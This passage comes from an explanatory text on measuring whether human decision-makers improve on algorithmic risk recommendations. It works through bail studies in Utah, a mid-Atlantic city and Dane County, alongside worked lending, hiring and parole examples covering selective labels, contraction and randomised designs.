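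For some defendants, the judge's file also included the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that uses age and eight facts about criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new offence or a violent one. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. The researchers chose these defendants at random, but cash bail was not randomly assigned, so estimating its effects still requires adjustment.

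The data cover the first arrests of 9,855 people. "Release" means the judge did not require cash bail, so some "released" defendants stayed in custody for other reasons, such as earlier charges.

| PSA recommendation and judge's decision | Share of cases, PSA not shown | Rearrested | Share of cases, PSA shown | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, judge released | 13.3% | 9.8% | 18.0% | 11.8% |
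| Release, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 14.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
| Not release, judge released | 5.0% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
| Not release, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 23.9% |

(The shares in the last row come from subtraction.)

The 52.7% and 46.1% are shares of all cases in each group, not the rates at which judges rejected release recommendations. Without the PSA, judges set cash bail in 80% of the cases where it would have recommended release (52.7/66.0). With the PSA, they did so in 72% (46.1/64.1). The similar shares of cases with release recommendations, 66.0% and 64.1%, support this reading, because random assignment should make them about equal. If 52.7% and 46.1% were rejection rates, those shares would have to be about 28% and 33%.

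The raw rearrest rates follow the same pattern as in the hospital example. Among defendants whose judges saw a PSA recommendation to release them, police rearrested 14.8% within two years after an override and 11.8% after an acceptance. The judges may have identified riskier people, cash bail may have made rearrest more likely, or both. But time in jail lowers the measured rearrest rate, because the study counts no new offences while a defendant is in custody.

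### Adjusting for the affidavits

The researchers obtained the affidavits and other materials that the judges had seen. Age, charges and past convictions are easy to include in a statistical model, but a written account of an arrest isn't. Almost every affidavit is unique, so matching cases on identical text would leave almost nothing to compare. A model given the full text might also predict each decision so well that positivity failed.

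Imai and colleagues therefore compressed the texts. They prompted an open-source language model to reproduce each affidavit word for word and saved the internal numerical representation it formed as it did so. A second neural network then reduced this long list of numbers to a shorter one, keeping what helped to predict the judge's decision and the defendant's outcome. They used the shorter list in the analysis alongside the recorded facts about the case.

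Their estimates combine weighting with a model that predicts outcomes, and use the weighted prediction errors to correct the predictions. In the hospital, suppose the model predicted 30% harm among discharged severe patients when the true rate was 50%. The errors for the 20 such patients, weighted by 5, would add the missing 20 points. In large samples, the estimate is right if either the probabilities behind the weights or the predictions are right. The method can't correct for private information missing from both.

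### How the results depend on values

Imai and colleagues sort defendants into four groups by whether they would be rearrested after release and after cash bail. "Safe" defendants would be rearrested under neither decision, "hopeless" defendants under both, "preventable" defendants only after release, and "backlash" defendants only after cash bail. A conventional risk score predicts what happens after release, so it can't distinguish preventable defendants from hopeless ones.

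In an invented example, 60 of 100 defendants are safe, 10 are preventable, 5 are backlash and 25 are hopeless. Each rearrest counts as a loss of 1 unit and each use of cash bail as a loss of 0.2. Releasing everyone leads to 35 rearrests. Setting cash bail for everyone leads to 30 rearrests, plus a loss of 20 units from the bail itself.

If rearrests after cash bail are given zero weight, as the risk score approach implies, cash bail appears to save 35 units, for a net gain of 15. Counting those rearrests in full reduces the saving to 5 units and results in a net loss of 15.

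The calculation uses only the totals of 35 and 30, so it can be done without knowing which defendants were preventable, which no one could determine from a log. The study considers only values that can be calculated from totals in this way.

The researchers varied the cost of cash bail and the cost of a rearrest after it, each from zero up to the cost of a rearrest after release. They also varied "regret", chiefly an extra penalty for setting cash bail when release would have gone well. The answer to whether the PSA improved decisions changed with these values:

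- The more costly cash bail is, the wider the range of other values for which decisions made with the PSA come out ahead. Judges who saw it released 23.6% of defendants, compared with 18.3% for those who did not.
- Introducing a small regret penalty also tends to favour the PSA, but the effect fades as the penalty grows.
- Giving more weight to rearrests after cash bail generally favours the PSA as well. For violent rearrests with no regret penalty, it does the opposite.

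For some combinations of values, the data can't show which set of decisions was better. The study also searches for the best simple rule under each combination. That rule sometimes calls for much less cash bail than the judges set and sometimes for more. As cash bail and regret count more heavily against a decision, the rule's estimated value falls less than that of the judges' decisions. This is partly because the researchers choose a new rule for each combination, while the judges' decisions stay the same.

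### What the Utah record could still lack

Some of these findings depend more on the adjustment than others. Imai and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no decision, random assignment is enough in principle to compare judges who saw the PSA with judges who did not. The estimates for the best rule, or for following the PSA automatically, require bail decisions to be unconfounded.

The most obvious possible gap is information from the judges' own online searches, which is not among the listed adjustment variables, although past charges and convictions are. If a judge found an old arrest that the PSA's inputs left out and set cash bail because of it, that arrest would distort the comparison in the same way as severity in the hospital example.

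County isn't on the list either. If judges in one county release more people and its police also make more arrests, location would confound the comparison, unless the affidavits reveal it and the compressed text preserves it. The researchers assume that the text their network compresses keeps every detail of an affidavit that influenced both the judge and the outcome, but they can't verify this from the data.

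For some kinds of case, there are also few outcomes to compare. When the PSA did not recommend release, judges released only about 15% of defendants, so each released defendant has to represent roughly seven. If judges never release people accused of certain serious offences, weighting cannot show what would have happened if they had been released. The study also excludes people whose out-of-state records the software couldn't read, so its results may not apply to them.

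Most bail courts and hospitals have a harder task than the Utah researchers did, because a judge at a hearing listens to lawyers and watches the defendant, and a doctor examines the patient in person. A copy of the file made afterwards would not capture everything the judge or doctor learned that way.

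## What do differences between operators reveal?

Suppose the lender's software sends each new application to whichever credit officer is free. A lenient officer approves 80 of her 100 applicants, and 12 of those 80 default. A strict officer approves 60 of his 100, and 6 of those 60 default. Neither officer chose which applicants to see, so over a large caseload the two groups should be alike on average, even in things the officers notice that aren't in the log. Economists call this near-random or quasi-random assignment, because the work queue has much the same effect as an experiment.

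Each officer's log alone gives only a wide range for how many of 100 applicants would default if they all got loans. The strict officer saw 6 defaults and refused 40 people, so his range is 6 to 46. The lenient officer's range is 12 to 32. If the two groups of applicants are alike and we ignore chance differences, her range applies to both. Then between 6 and 26 of the 40 people the strict officer refused would have defaulted, whereas his log alone allowed anything from 0 to 40. We can narrow the range this way without assuming anything about how either officer picks applicants.

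### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to compare a model with human decision-makers in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, contraction, starts with a lenient operator's approvals, whose outcomes are known. It then removes the cases that the model ranks riskiest until the approval rate matches that of a stricter operator. Here, the analyst removes 20 of the lenient officer's 80 loans, and 8 of those 20 turn out to have defaulted:

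| Who chooses | Approved, out of 100 | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient officer | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Strict officer | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Lenient officer, then the model removes 20 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% |

The strict officer made 20 fewer loans than the lenient one and had 6 fewer defaults. Using the model to cut the same number of loans avoided 8 defaults. At an approval rate of 60%, the model seems to pick better borrowers than the strict officer. But with 60 loans on each side, the gap of 3.3 percentage points in default rates has a standard error of about 5 points. With 1,500 on each side, the standard error would fall to about 1 point.

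The comparison is valid only if the two officers received similar applicants. If the software sent difficult cases to the strict officer because he was more experienced, his higher default rate would be weak evidence about his judgement. The comparison also requires that a loan's outcome not depend on which officer approves it.

The 60 remaining loans may differ from the 60 that the model alone would have approved, because the lenient officer had already refused 20 applicants. The two sets are the same if all 20 are among the 40 applicants that the model ranks riskiest. But if 5 of the 20 rank among its safest 60, the model alone would have approved those 5 in place of the 5 riskiest of the remaining loans. If the replaced loans included 1 of the 4 defaults, the model alone would have had between 3 and 8 defaults, depending on how many of the 5 refused applicants would have defaulted. The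 strict officer had 6, so the lender could no longer tell whether the model or the strict officer was better.

The lender can check how far the model and the lenient officer agree about whom to refuse, since it has scores for refused applicants too. It can't use contraction to judge the model at an approval rate above 80%, because no officer approved more than 80% of applicants.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a "heuristic". It also describes an alternative, in which the analyst assumes a bad outcome for any case that several decision-makers consistently reject. This fills in some of the missing outcomes, but if all the lender's officers shared a prejudice against self-employed applicants, the analyst would record the applicants they consistently rejected as defaults, including any who would have repaid.

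Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues also used near-random assignment to study bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They concluded that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. They compared the algorithm with judges working without it, whereas an organisation with paired records usually wants to know whether people who have seen a recommendation improve on it when they override it.

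### Judges compared at their own release rates

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this question among bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone whose new-arrest score was 6, about 16% of defendants, and some form of release for everyone else.

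The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The outcome is misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ended. The misconduct rate was 14.8 percentage points higher among defendants released against the algorithm's advice than among those released in line with it. The algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier, so this gap is not evidence that the judges decided badly.

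The study instead compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the researchers estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who accepts the algorithm's ranking but applies a stricter cut-off will have exactly the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any difference must come from ranking defendants differently.

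Let M_j be the misconduct rate among the defendants whom judge j released. Let M_s be the rate if the court had instead released everyone with a score of s or less, where s is the cutoff that gives the same release rate as the judge's. The effect of the judge's discretion is M_j − M_s. A positive number means the judge did worse than the algorithm.

Selective labels make M_s hard to estimate, because some low-scoring defendants stayed in jail. An analyst might use only the low-scoring defendants whom judges released. Let D = 1 mean release, and let Y(1) be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct after release and 0 otherwise. The comparison then gives

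M_j − E[Y(1) | D = 1, score ≤ s] = (M_j − M_s) + (E[Y(1) | score ≤ s] − E[Y(1) | D = 1, score ≤ s]).

The first bracket on the right is the effect the analyst wants. The second is selection bias, the difference in risk between all low-scoring defendants and those whom judges released.

For example, suppose that 1,000 defendants have scores of s or less. Judges release 900, of whom 117 (13%) commit misconduct. If 25 of the 100 detained defendants would also have committed misconduct if released, the rate for the whole group is 142 in 1,000, or 14.2%. A judge whose rate is 15% looks 2 points worse than the algorithm but is only 0.8 points worse. The other 1.2 points arise because the analyst estimated the algorithm's rate from released defendants only, after judges had detained some people who were riskier than their scores suggested.

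### Extending the line to full release

Near-random assignment can be used to estimate M_s. If one judge released every defendant with a score of s or less, the misconduct rate among them would be the group's average risk. That average would also apply to other judges' defendants in the same score range, since the judges saw similar defendants.

Where no judge releases everyone in the group, the researchers extrapolate. They plot each judge's release rate within the group against the misconduct rate of those released, fit a straight line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. If judges who released 80% of the group had a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who released 90% had a rate of 13%, the line would reach 14% at full release. They repeat this for a range of score cut-offs and join the results to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

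At full release, the line reaches 14.7% for all defendants (standard error 1.0 point) and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing (standard error 0.8 points).

| Result | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct added by the judges' discretion | 2.4 points | 0.5 |
| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 14.1 |

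The extra 2.4 points are about 15% of the average misconduct rate. The remaining 10% of judges, about six of the 62, did better than the algorithm. The 90% and 10% figures allow for chance variation in the judges' results, which would otherwise make some judges look better or worse than they were. Angelova and colleagues repeat both figures in the abstract of the journal version, and say there that "most" judges made overrides no better than random. The 2.4 points, the 69% and the other detailed figures here come from their September 2023 working paper.

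Releasing defendants at random would give an average misconduct rate of 14.7% at any release rate. The defendants whom judges released had a rate of 15.9%, so the judges seem to have released people slightly riskier than average. This finding is much less secure than the comparison with the algorithm. The gap of 1.2 points is little more than the standard error of the 14.7%, and the 69% could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

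Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have led to a lower misconduct rate than the judges achieved. But because the judges released only 83% of defendants, releasing everyone would still have raised the number committing misconduct, from about 5,000 to about 5,600 over the period. A city that cares about the total number of offences therefore can't judge a release policy by its misconduct rate alone.

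The 2.4-point figure describes whole caseloads. A judge who does worse than the algorithm overall may still have made some excellent overrides, but this method can't identify them. The result also doesn't settle how courts elsewhere should use algorithms, and a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests a different conclusion.

Without near-random assignment, we could have learned almost nothing from the data about how many judges do worse than the algorithm. The share would be 0% if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct and 98% if none would have. A court with the same number of records but no way to compare judges with similar caseloads could not narrow that range.

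### What the better judges did

The differences between judges were not just luck, because they persisted from the first half of each judge's cases to the second. The researchers estimated performance separately in each half for the 54 judges with enough cases in both. A judge predicted to be 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second.

The estimates are too noisy to rank individual judges reliably. For further analysis, the researchers called a judge low-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and high-skill otherwise. A judge with an 80% probability therefore counts as high-skill. As a group, the high-skill judges had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill judges 3.5 points above.

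High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The researchers then trained a model of each group's usual habits, which predicted its release decisions from only the facts the algorithm used. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own habits, and low-skill judges did worse. Private information most likely helped the high-skill judges and misled the low-skill ones.

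One test measured how judges' decisions changed after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. Such a case provides very little information about the next defendant, but release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts. Low-skill judges accounted for the fall, which was mostly among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed.

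In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail, while low-skill judges reported giving more weight to race. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. With only 62 judges and several characteristics tested, the police result could be due to chance.

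### What the bail result assumes

The study evaluates every judge by the same goal. The law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases riskier people than necessary is failing at the assigned task. But *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* notes that judges may also care about racial inequities, or about violent crime more than other crime. A judge who accepts more missed court dates to prevent violence could look unskilled when all misconduct counts equally.

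Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analyzed missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests separately. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also checked racial fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of judges had smaller disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so a trade-off between fairness and accuracy doesn't explain the judges' poor results.

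These checks can't cover a goal that nobody measured. The Virginia officer who overrode release recommendations because she feared a defendant would overdose might do badly on a test based on arrests and court dates, even if she saved lives. Courthouse News' *Can Algorithms Help Judges Make Decisions* quotes economist Ashesh Rambachan as writing that the effects of replacing judges with algorithms "depend on the policy maker's objective". Angelova and colleagues name sentencing and college admissions as areas where decision-makers have several legitimate goals. A lender may also have several, such as profit, fair treatment and keeping long-standing customers.

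The extrapolation can also go wrong. A judge's skill matters less as her release rate approaches 100%, because she detains fewer people. Suppose the true average risk in some group is 15% and stricter judges are worse at spotting risk. Judges who release 80% have a misconduct rate of 16%, and judges who release 95% have a rate of 14.8%. A straight line through these points reaches 14.4% at full release, which is 0.6 points too low and would make the algorithm look better than it was.

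In the study's most useful check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate at each cut-off, then allowed the remaining defendants to be as safe or as risky as possible. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result changed little because, at the lower scores, at least one judge had usually released everyone. Another organisation may have no such operators. If the lender's most lenient officer approves 80% of applicants, the outcomes of the other 20% under full approval have to be estimated by extending the line.

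An advantage of this approach is that it allows judges to rank defendants differently. Many studies that use differences between judges assume monotonicity, which here means that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Under that assumption, two judges with the same release rate would release the same people and have the same misconduct rate, so the assumption would make no sense in a study of whether some judges are better than others.

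Assignment was near random only among defendants arrested at the same time and place. A core group of judges covered the day shifts, while others covered nights, weekends and holidays. A difference between a night judge and a day judge could therefore partly reflect who gets arrested at night. After adjusting for shift and date, the researchers found that judges had similar caseloads on every recorded characteristic. This makes it more plausible that the caseloads also matched on unrecorded ones, but can't prove it. The adjustment assumes that a shift raises or lowers every judge's rates by the same amount, although the results were similar without that assumption.

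The method also assumes that a defendant's risk of misconduct after release doesn't depend on which judge decides the case. But judges can order drug treatment, counselling or supervision. At the same risk score, high-skill judges were 12.8 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set drug and alcohol conditions. If those conditions prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' apparent skill at choosing whom to release is really the effect of the conditions. The city might then gain more by extending the conditions to other judges' cases than by giving high-skill judges more freedom to override.

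An analyst who relies on differences between judges therefore no longer has to assume that the log contains everything the judges knew, but must make several other assumptions instead. These are easier to check because they concern how the court assigns cases and how results compare across its judges.

### Managers who make many exceptions

Operators in the same organisation often differ in how freely they override, even if nobody assigned their cases at random. Angelova and colleagues report that Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers with high override rates had worse hires overall.

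Suppose two managers each hire 50 people, and one makes 5 exceptions to a test's recommendations while the other makes 20. After a year, 35 of the first manager's hires are still in the job, compared with 30 of the second's. If the two managers had similar applicants and jobs to fill, the 15 extra exceptions went with 5 fewer lasting hires. Because this comparison includes all of each manager's hires, it avoids comparing people hired by exception with people hired on the test's advice, who differ in ways that the manager may have seen at interview.

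The same numbers could arise without any poor judgement. The second manager may run a branch in a town with few strong applicants and have to make exceptions to fill posts. Those hires might leave early whoever made the decision. The firm can partly check this by comparing the test scores of all applicants, since its log also includes recommendations for the people it turned down. It would also need to check that the jobs are equally hard to stay in.

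Even a sound comparison of this kind describes only the extra exceptions that a lenient manager makes and a cautious one doesn't. The cautious manager's 5 exceptions may all have been good. A firm that banned exceptions would lose those too, and the comparison doesn't show how much harm that would do.

High override rates do not always go with poor results. In the bail study, a judge's override rate had no significant relationship with performance. The medical studies that Angelova and colleagues cite also have mixed findings. In one, most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment. In another, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more.

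### When the score is wrong by accident

A software fault can create a different sort of natural experiment, because it changes the recommendation but not the case. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline whose staff decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. A fault had caused the software to show the wrong risk score for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

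In an invented example, staff investigate 70% of families whom the software correctly shows as high risk and 30% of those it correctly shows as low risk. The fault makes it show some low-risk families as high risk, and staff investigate 45% of these. They would have investigated 30% if they had ignored the screen and 70% if they had relied on it entirely. The wrong score therefore raised the investigation rate by 15 points, while the other information staff had kept it 25 points below the 70% expected from the screen alone.

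An ordinary log couldn't separate the score's influence from that of other signs of risk, since a family with a high score usually has those signs too. Duolingo's exam used fabricated alerts to make this kind of separation deliberately. An accidental fault has the advantage that staff are doing real work and have no reason to suspect a test.

The comparison still requires that the fault affected families with the same correct score more or less at random. If it mostly affected those with incomplete records, staff may have overridden more often because information was missing, without noticing anything wrong with the score. "Correct" means only the score that the model would have given without the fault. Staff who resist a mistaken score are considering something other than the displayed score, but the fault alone can't show whether their decisions protected more children.

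### Overrides in parole supervision

Near-random assignment helps only if the analysis compares operators. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies parole in Georgia, where an algorithm scores people from 1 to 10 after their release from prison. It recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. Parole officers can override the recommendation in either direction.

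The study covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off, at 5, 6, 8 or 9. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 15% of them and more lenient supervision for 11%. Within three years, police rearrested 55% of those supervised more strictly than recommended, 63% of those supervised more leniently and 62% of those supervised as recommended.

After adjusting for recorded differences, Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter overrides were associated with rearrest rates 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lenient overrides had no significant association with rearrest. They interpret these results as effects of the officers' decisions, and say that officers were randomly assigned to parolees.

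But their regression compares parolees whose officers overrode the algorithm with parolees whose officers did not. Random assignment makes officers' caseloads similar to one another, but the people an officer singles out for stricter supervision may still differ from the rest of that officer's caseload. Looking only at people near a cut-off doesn't solve this, because officers still choose which of them to treat differently.

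Assamidanov and Powell recognise that officers choose whom to override, and argue that this makes their estimate of the benefit too low. Officers were more likely to impose strict supervision on people with violent convictions, who might be expected to reoffend more.

Their data give reason to doubt this. The outcome includes arrests for any felony or misdemeanour, and in other respects the people under stricter supervision looked less likely to be arrested. They were slightly older than people whose officers followed the algorithm, and had fewer past arrests for drugs (an average of 1.26 versus 1.89) and for property crime (1.88 versus 2.18). Adding criminal history to the adjustment reduced the estimated benefit from 8.0 to 6.0 points, and unrecorded differences could account for more of the benefit.

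The smallest estimate, 5.2 points, comes from a version that also adjusts for supervision activities, such as drug tests and programme attendance. These activities follow the officer's decision, so adjusting for them may hide part of the decision's effect.

A comparison that used the assignment would look at officers' whole caseloads. Suppose two officers each receive 100 similar parolees. One raises the supervision level for 30, and police rearrest 58 of the 100. The other raises it for 10, and police rearrest 60. The stricter officer raised the level for 20 more people and had 2 fewer rearrests, so each extra override prevented 0.1 rearrests on average. This is a simple instrumental variable estimate, which uses the officer a person happens to get as a stand-in for a random change in supervision.

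It would need two further assumptions. The first is that the stricter officer would choose strict supervision for everyone the other officer would, plus the 20 extra people. The second, which is harder to accept, is that the officers affect rearrests differently only through their overrides. A bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city typically spent less than five minutes on a hearing, but a parole officer may deal with the same person for years. An officer who often chooses strict supervision may also be better at finding people work, or quicker to report a violation. The difference in rearrests would then reflect everything that officer does, not just the overrides.

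*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), a study of the US federal supervision system, seems less favourable to overrides. It examined cases in which officers departed from an instrument's risk categories, and its subtitle describes the result as "shuffling the risk deck without any improvements in prediction". The two findings could both be true. If an officer correctly identifies a dangerous person and stricter supervision then prevents a crime, an agency that scores officers only on how well their revised categories predict rearrest would count that success as a mistake.

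## What does an experiment add?

Rotating judges and software faults create useful comparisons by accident, but an analyst who relies on them has to argue that chance decided which judge or score each case got. An organisation can remove that doubt by randomising cases itself. For example, it can show operators the recommendation in a random half of cases and hide it in the other half, while the operators still make every decision.

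*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that this design identifies the difference between the error rates of a lender's officers in the two halves. Even unlimited data would not reveal either rate on its own, because the selective labels problem remains.

### Why the difference is identified

Suppose the invented lender splits 2,000 applications at random. Officers see the model's recommendation for 1,000 of them, with the results in the original loan table, and decide the other 1,000 without it:

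| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 615 | 610 |
| Approved and defaulted | 75 | 100 |
| Refused | 310 | 290 |

Officers can err by approving a loan that defaults or by refusing an applicant who would have repaid. The lender sees only the first kind of error. Let G be the number of applicants in each group who would repay if they got a loan. Because the lender split the applications at random, G is the same in both groups apart from chance.

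Officers who saw the recommendation approved 615 of these G good borrowers, so they wrongly refused G − 615. Officers who did not see it wrongly refused G − 610. G cancels in the difference, so showing the recommendation led to 5 fewer wrongful refusals. It also led to 25 fewer defaults, for a total of 30 fewer errors per 1,000 applications.

The lender still doesn't know G, which could be anything from 615 to 900. Depending on G, the officers who saw the recommendation made between 75 and 360 errors, and the others made between 105 and 390. The officers who saw it made 30 fewer errors whatever the value of G.

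In general, the error rate with the recommendation minus the error rate without it is

[P(approved, defaults | shown) − P(approved, defaults | hidden)] − [P(approved, repays | shown) − P(approved, repays | hidden)].

The lender can calculate every term from its log, and it can give the two kinds of error different costs. If a default costs five times as much as refusing a good borrower, showing the recommendation saves 25 × 5 + 5 = 130 units per 1,000 applications. The lender can't calculate exact changes in measures that divide by G, because it doesn't know G. For example, it knows that the share of good borrowers whom officers refuse falls, but not the exact size of the drop, which is 5/G.

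This method needs a lot of data, because G will differ between the two groups by chance. With 1,000 applications in each group, the reduction of 30 errors has a standard error of about 29, so the recommendation might have had no effect. With 10,000 in each, the standard error would be about 9 errors per 1,000 applications. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjust for recorded features, which can reduce this noise.

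### What the design assumes

The comparison is valid however much private information officers use, because the analyst compares two randomly assigned groups of applicants, not approved applicants with refused ones. This is a major advantage over matching and weighting.

The design requires single blinding, which here means that applicants don't know whether the officer saw a recommendation. More precisely, showing the recommendation must not affect the outcome except by changing the decision. If an officer tells a borrower that the computer rated her highly, and this makes her try harder to repay, G is no longer the same in both groups. The condition also fails if officers who see a favourable score set a higher credit limit, since the larger loan may be harder to repay.

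A recommendation in one case must also have no effect on decisions in other cases. An officer who sees the model's recommendations in some cases may start to imitate them in cases where none is shown. Decisions in the two groups would then be more alike, and the lender would underestimate the model's influence. The lender could instead assign each officer or each week to a single condition, but this would leave far fewer independent units to compare, and habits can carry over from one week to the next.

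### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that the Utah study also examined, in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judicial officer called a commissioner (the "judge" in their paper) chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The tool recommends one or the other.

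The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, according to Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final report. The commissioner received the tool's report in a random half of hearings. The error-rate analysis uses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the numbers in two tables, combined here:

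| Tool recommended | Judge chose | Tool hidden (943 cases) | Tool shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges made the decision the tool recommended in 69.9% of cases when they did not see the recommendation and in 75.5% when they did, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). An ordinary log would provide only the 75.5% figure.

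The share of cases in which a judge switched to follow the tool could be anywhere from 5.6% to 30.1%, because some judges may have switched away from it. McLaughlin and Spiess assume monotonicity, which in their model means that a recommendation can only move a decision towards the recommended action. If that holds in Dane County, judges switched to follow the tool in 5.6% of cases.

About one in four people got cash bail whether or not judges saw the tool, but showing it changed which people got cash bail. When the tool recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 52% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 43% if they did not.

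These changes did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if it gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is rearrested, or cash bail to someone who would have done neither. They analyse missed court dates, new offences and new violent offences separately, and for all three, the differences in total errors and in each kind of error were small and not statistically significant.

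The preprint describes these results as an illustration of the method because they cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. Griffin and colleagues' summary of the final report also reports no benefit from the tool. During the follow-up, 28% of defendants in the group with the tool were charged with or arrested for new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

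### Better decisions and better outcomes

Comparing error rates is a different test from comparing rearrest rates. Cash bail counts as a correct decision for someone who would offend if released without it, even if that person pays the bail and offends anyway. A tool could therefore lower the error rate without preventing any crime.

Griffin and colleagues suspect that bail rarely changed behaviour in Dane County. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court after one bail decision but not after another. If so, even a very accurate tool could have had little effect on crime. The preprint acknowledges that its error measure considers only what would happen after a signature bond. The Utah study addresses this problem by dividing defendants into four groups, but this requires more assumptions.

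Griffin and colleagues' other explanation is that the tool did a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones. Defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. But this comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended. If judges detained the riskiest of the high-scoring defendants, the tool would look less predictive than it was. Griffin and colleagues call both explanations their best guesses.

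The blinding was also imperfect. Prosecutors and defence lawyers received the tool's report in the same hearings as the commissioner. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing in which the commissioner announced a signature bond and said the decision went along with the assessment. A defendant who hears this learns that the commissioner had the report, though that knowledge seems unlikely to change many people's behaviour.

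Supervision is a more serious concern, because the full recommendation also covered how closely to supervise a defendant. If commissioners who saw it ordered closer supervision for people they released, the tool could have affected rearrests without changing the choice between bail and a bond. The error-rate analysis leaves out release conditions such as supervision.

### Judging a model that never decides

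No defendant in Dane County had bail set by the tool alone, yet the trial still places limits on how well it would have done. The loan example shows how. In each group of 1,000, the model recommends approving 700 applicants. Suppose the officers dealt with them as follows:

| Applicants the model would approve | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 567 | 525 |
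| Approved and defaulted | 63 | 70 |
| Refused | 70 | 105 |

Apart from chance differences, the two groups have the same number of good borrowers and the same number of bad ones. The first column shows that at least 567 of the 700 would repay, and the second that at least 70 would default. So if the model decided alone, between 70 and 133 of its 700 loans would default. The experiment narrows this range, which would be 63 to 133 from the first column alone.

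The model alone would make 20 fewer errors than officers who see its recommendation if there are 70 defaults, and 106 more if there are 133. It would make between 50 fewer and 76 more errors than officers who work without it. G cancels from each comparison, as before.

The ranges are narrow when operators seldom refuse people whom the model would approve, because those are the cases with missing outcomes. In Dane County, judges overrode a signature-bond recommendation and set cash bail in only 7% to 9% of cases. They more often overrode a cash-bail recommendation and granted a signature bond, and the researchers could see what happened in those cases.

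The tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than judges did. For new violent offences, it would also have made significantly more errors in total. Whether the tool or the judges did better depends on the weight given to an unnecessary cash bail relative to a harmful release. According to the preprint, judges without the tool were clearly better once that weight reached 1.63 for missed court dates, or 0.35 for violent offences. At lower weights the result was ambiguous, and the tool was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

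The same method can evaluate any rule an analyst can run on the old cases, even one that did not exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3's choices were also harsher than the judges' and included more errors. This result covers one older model with one prompt, so a county considering a newer model would have to run the analysis again.

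### Why two bail studies seem to disagree

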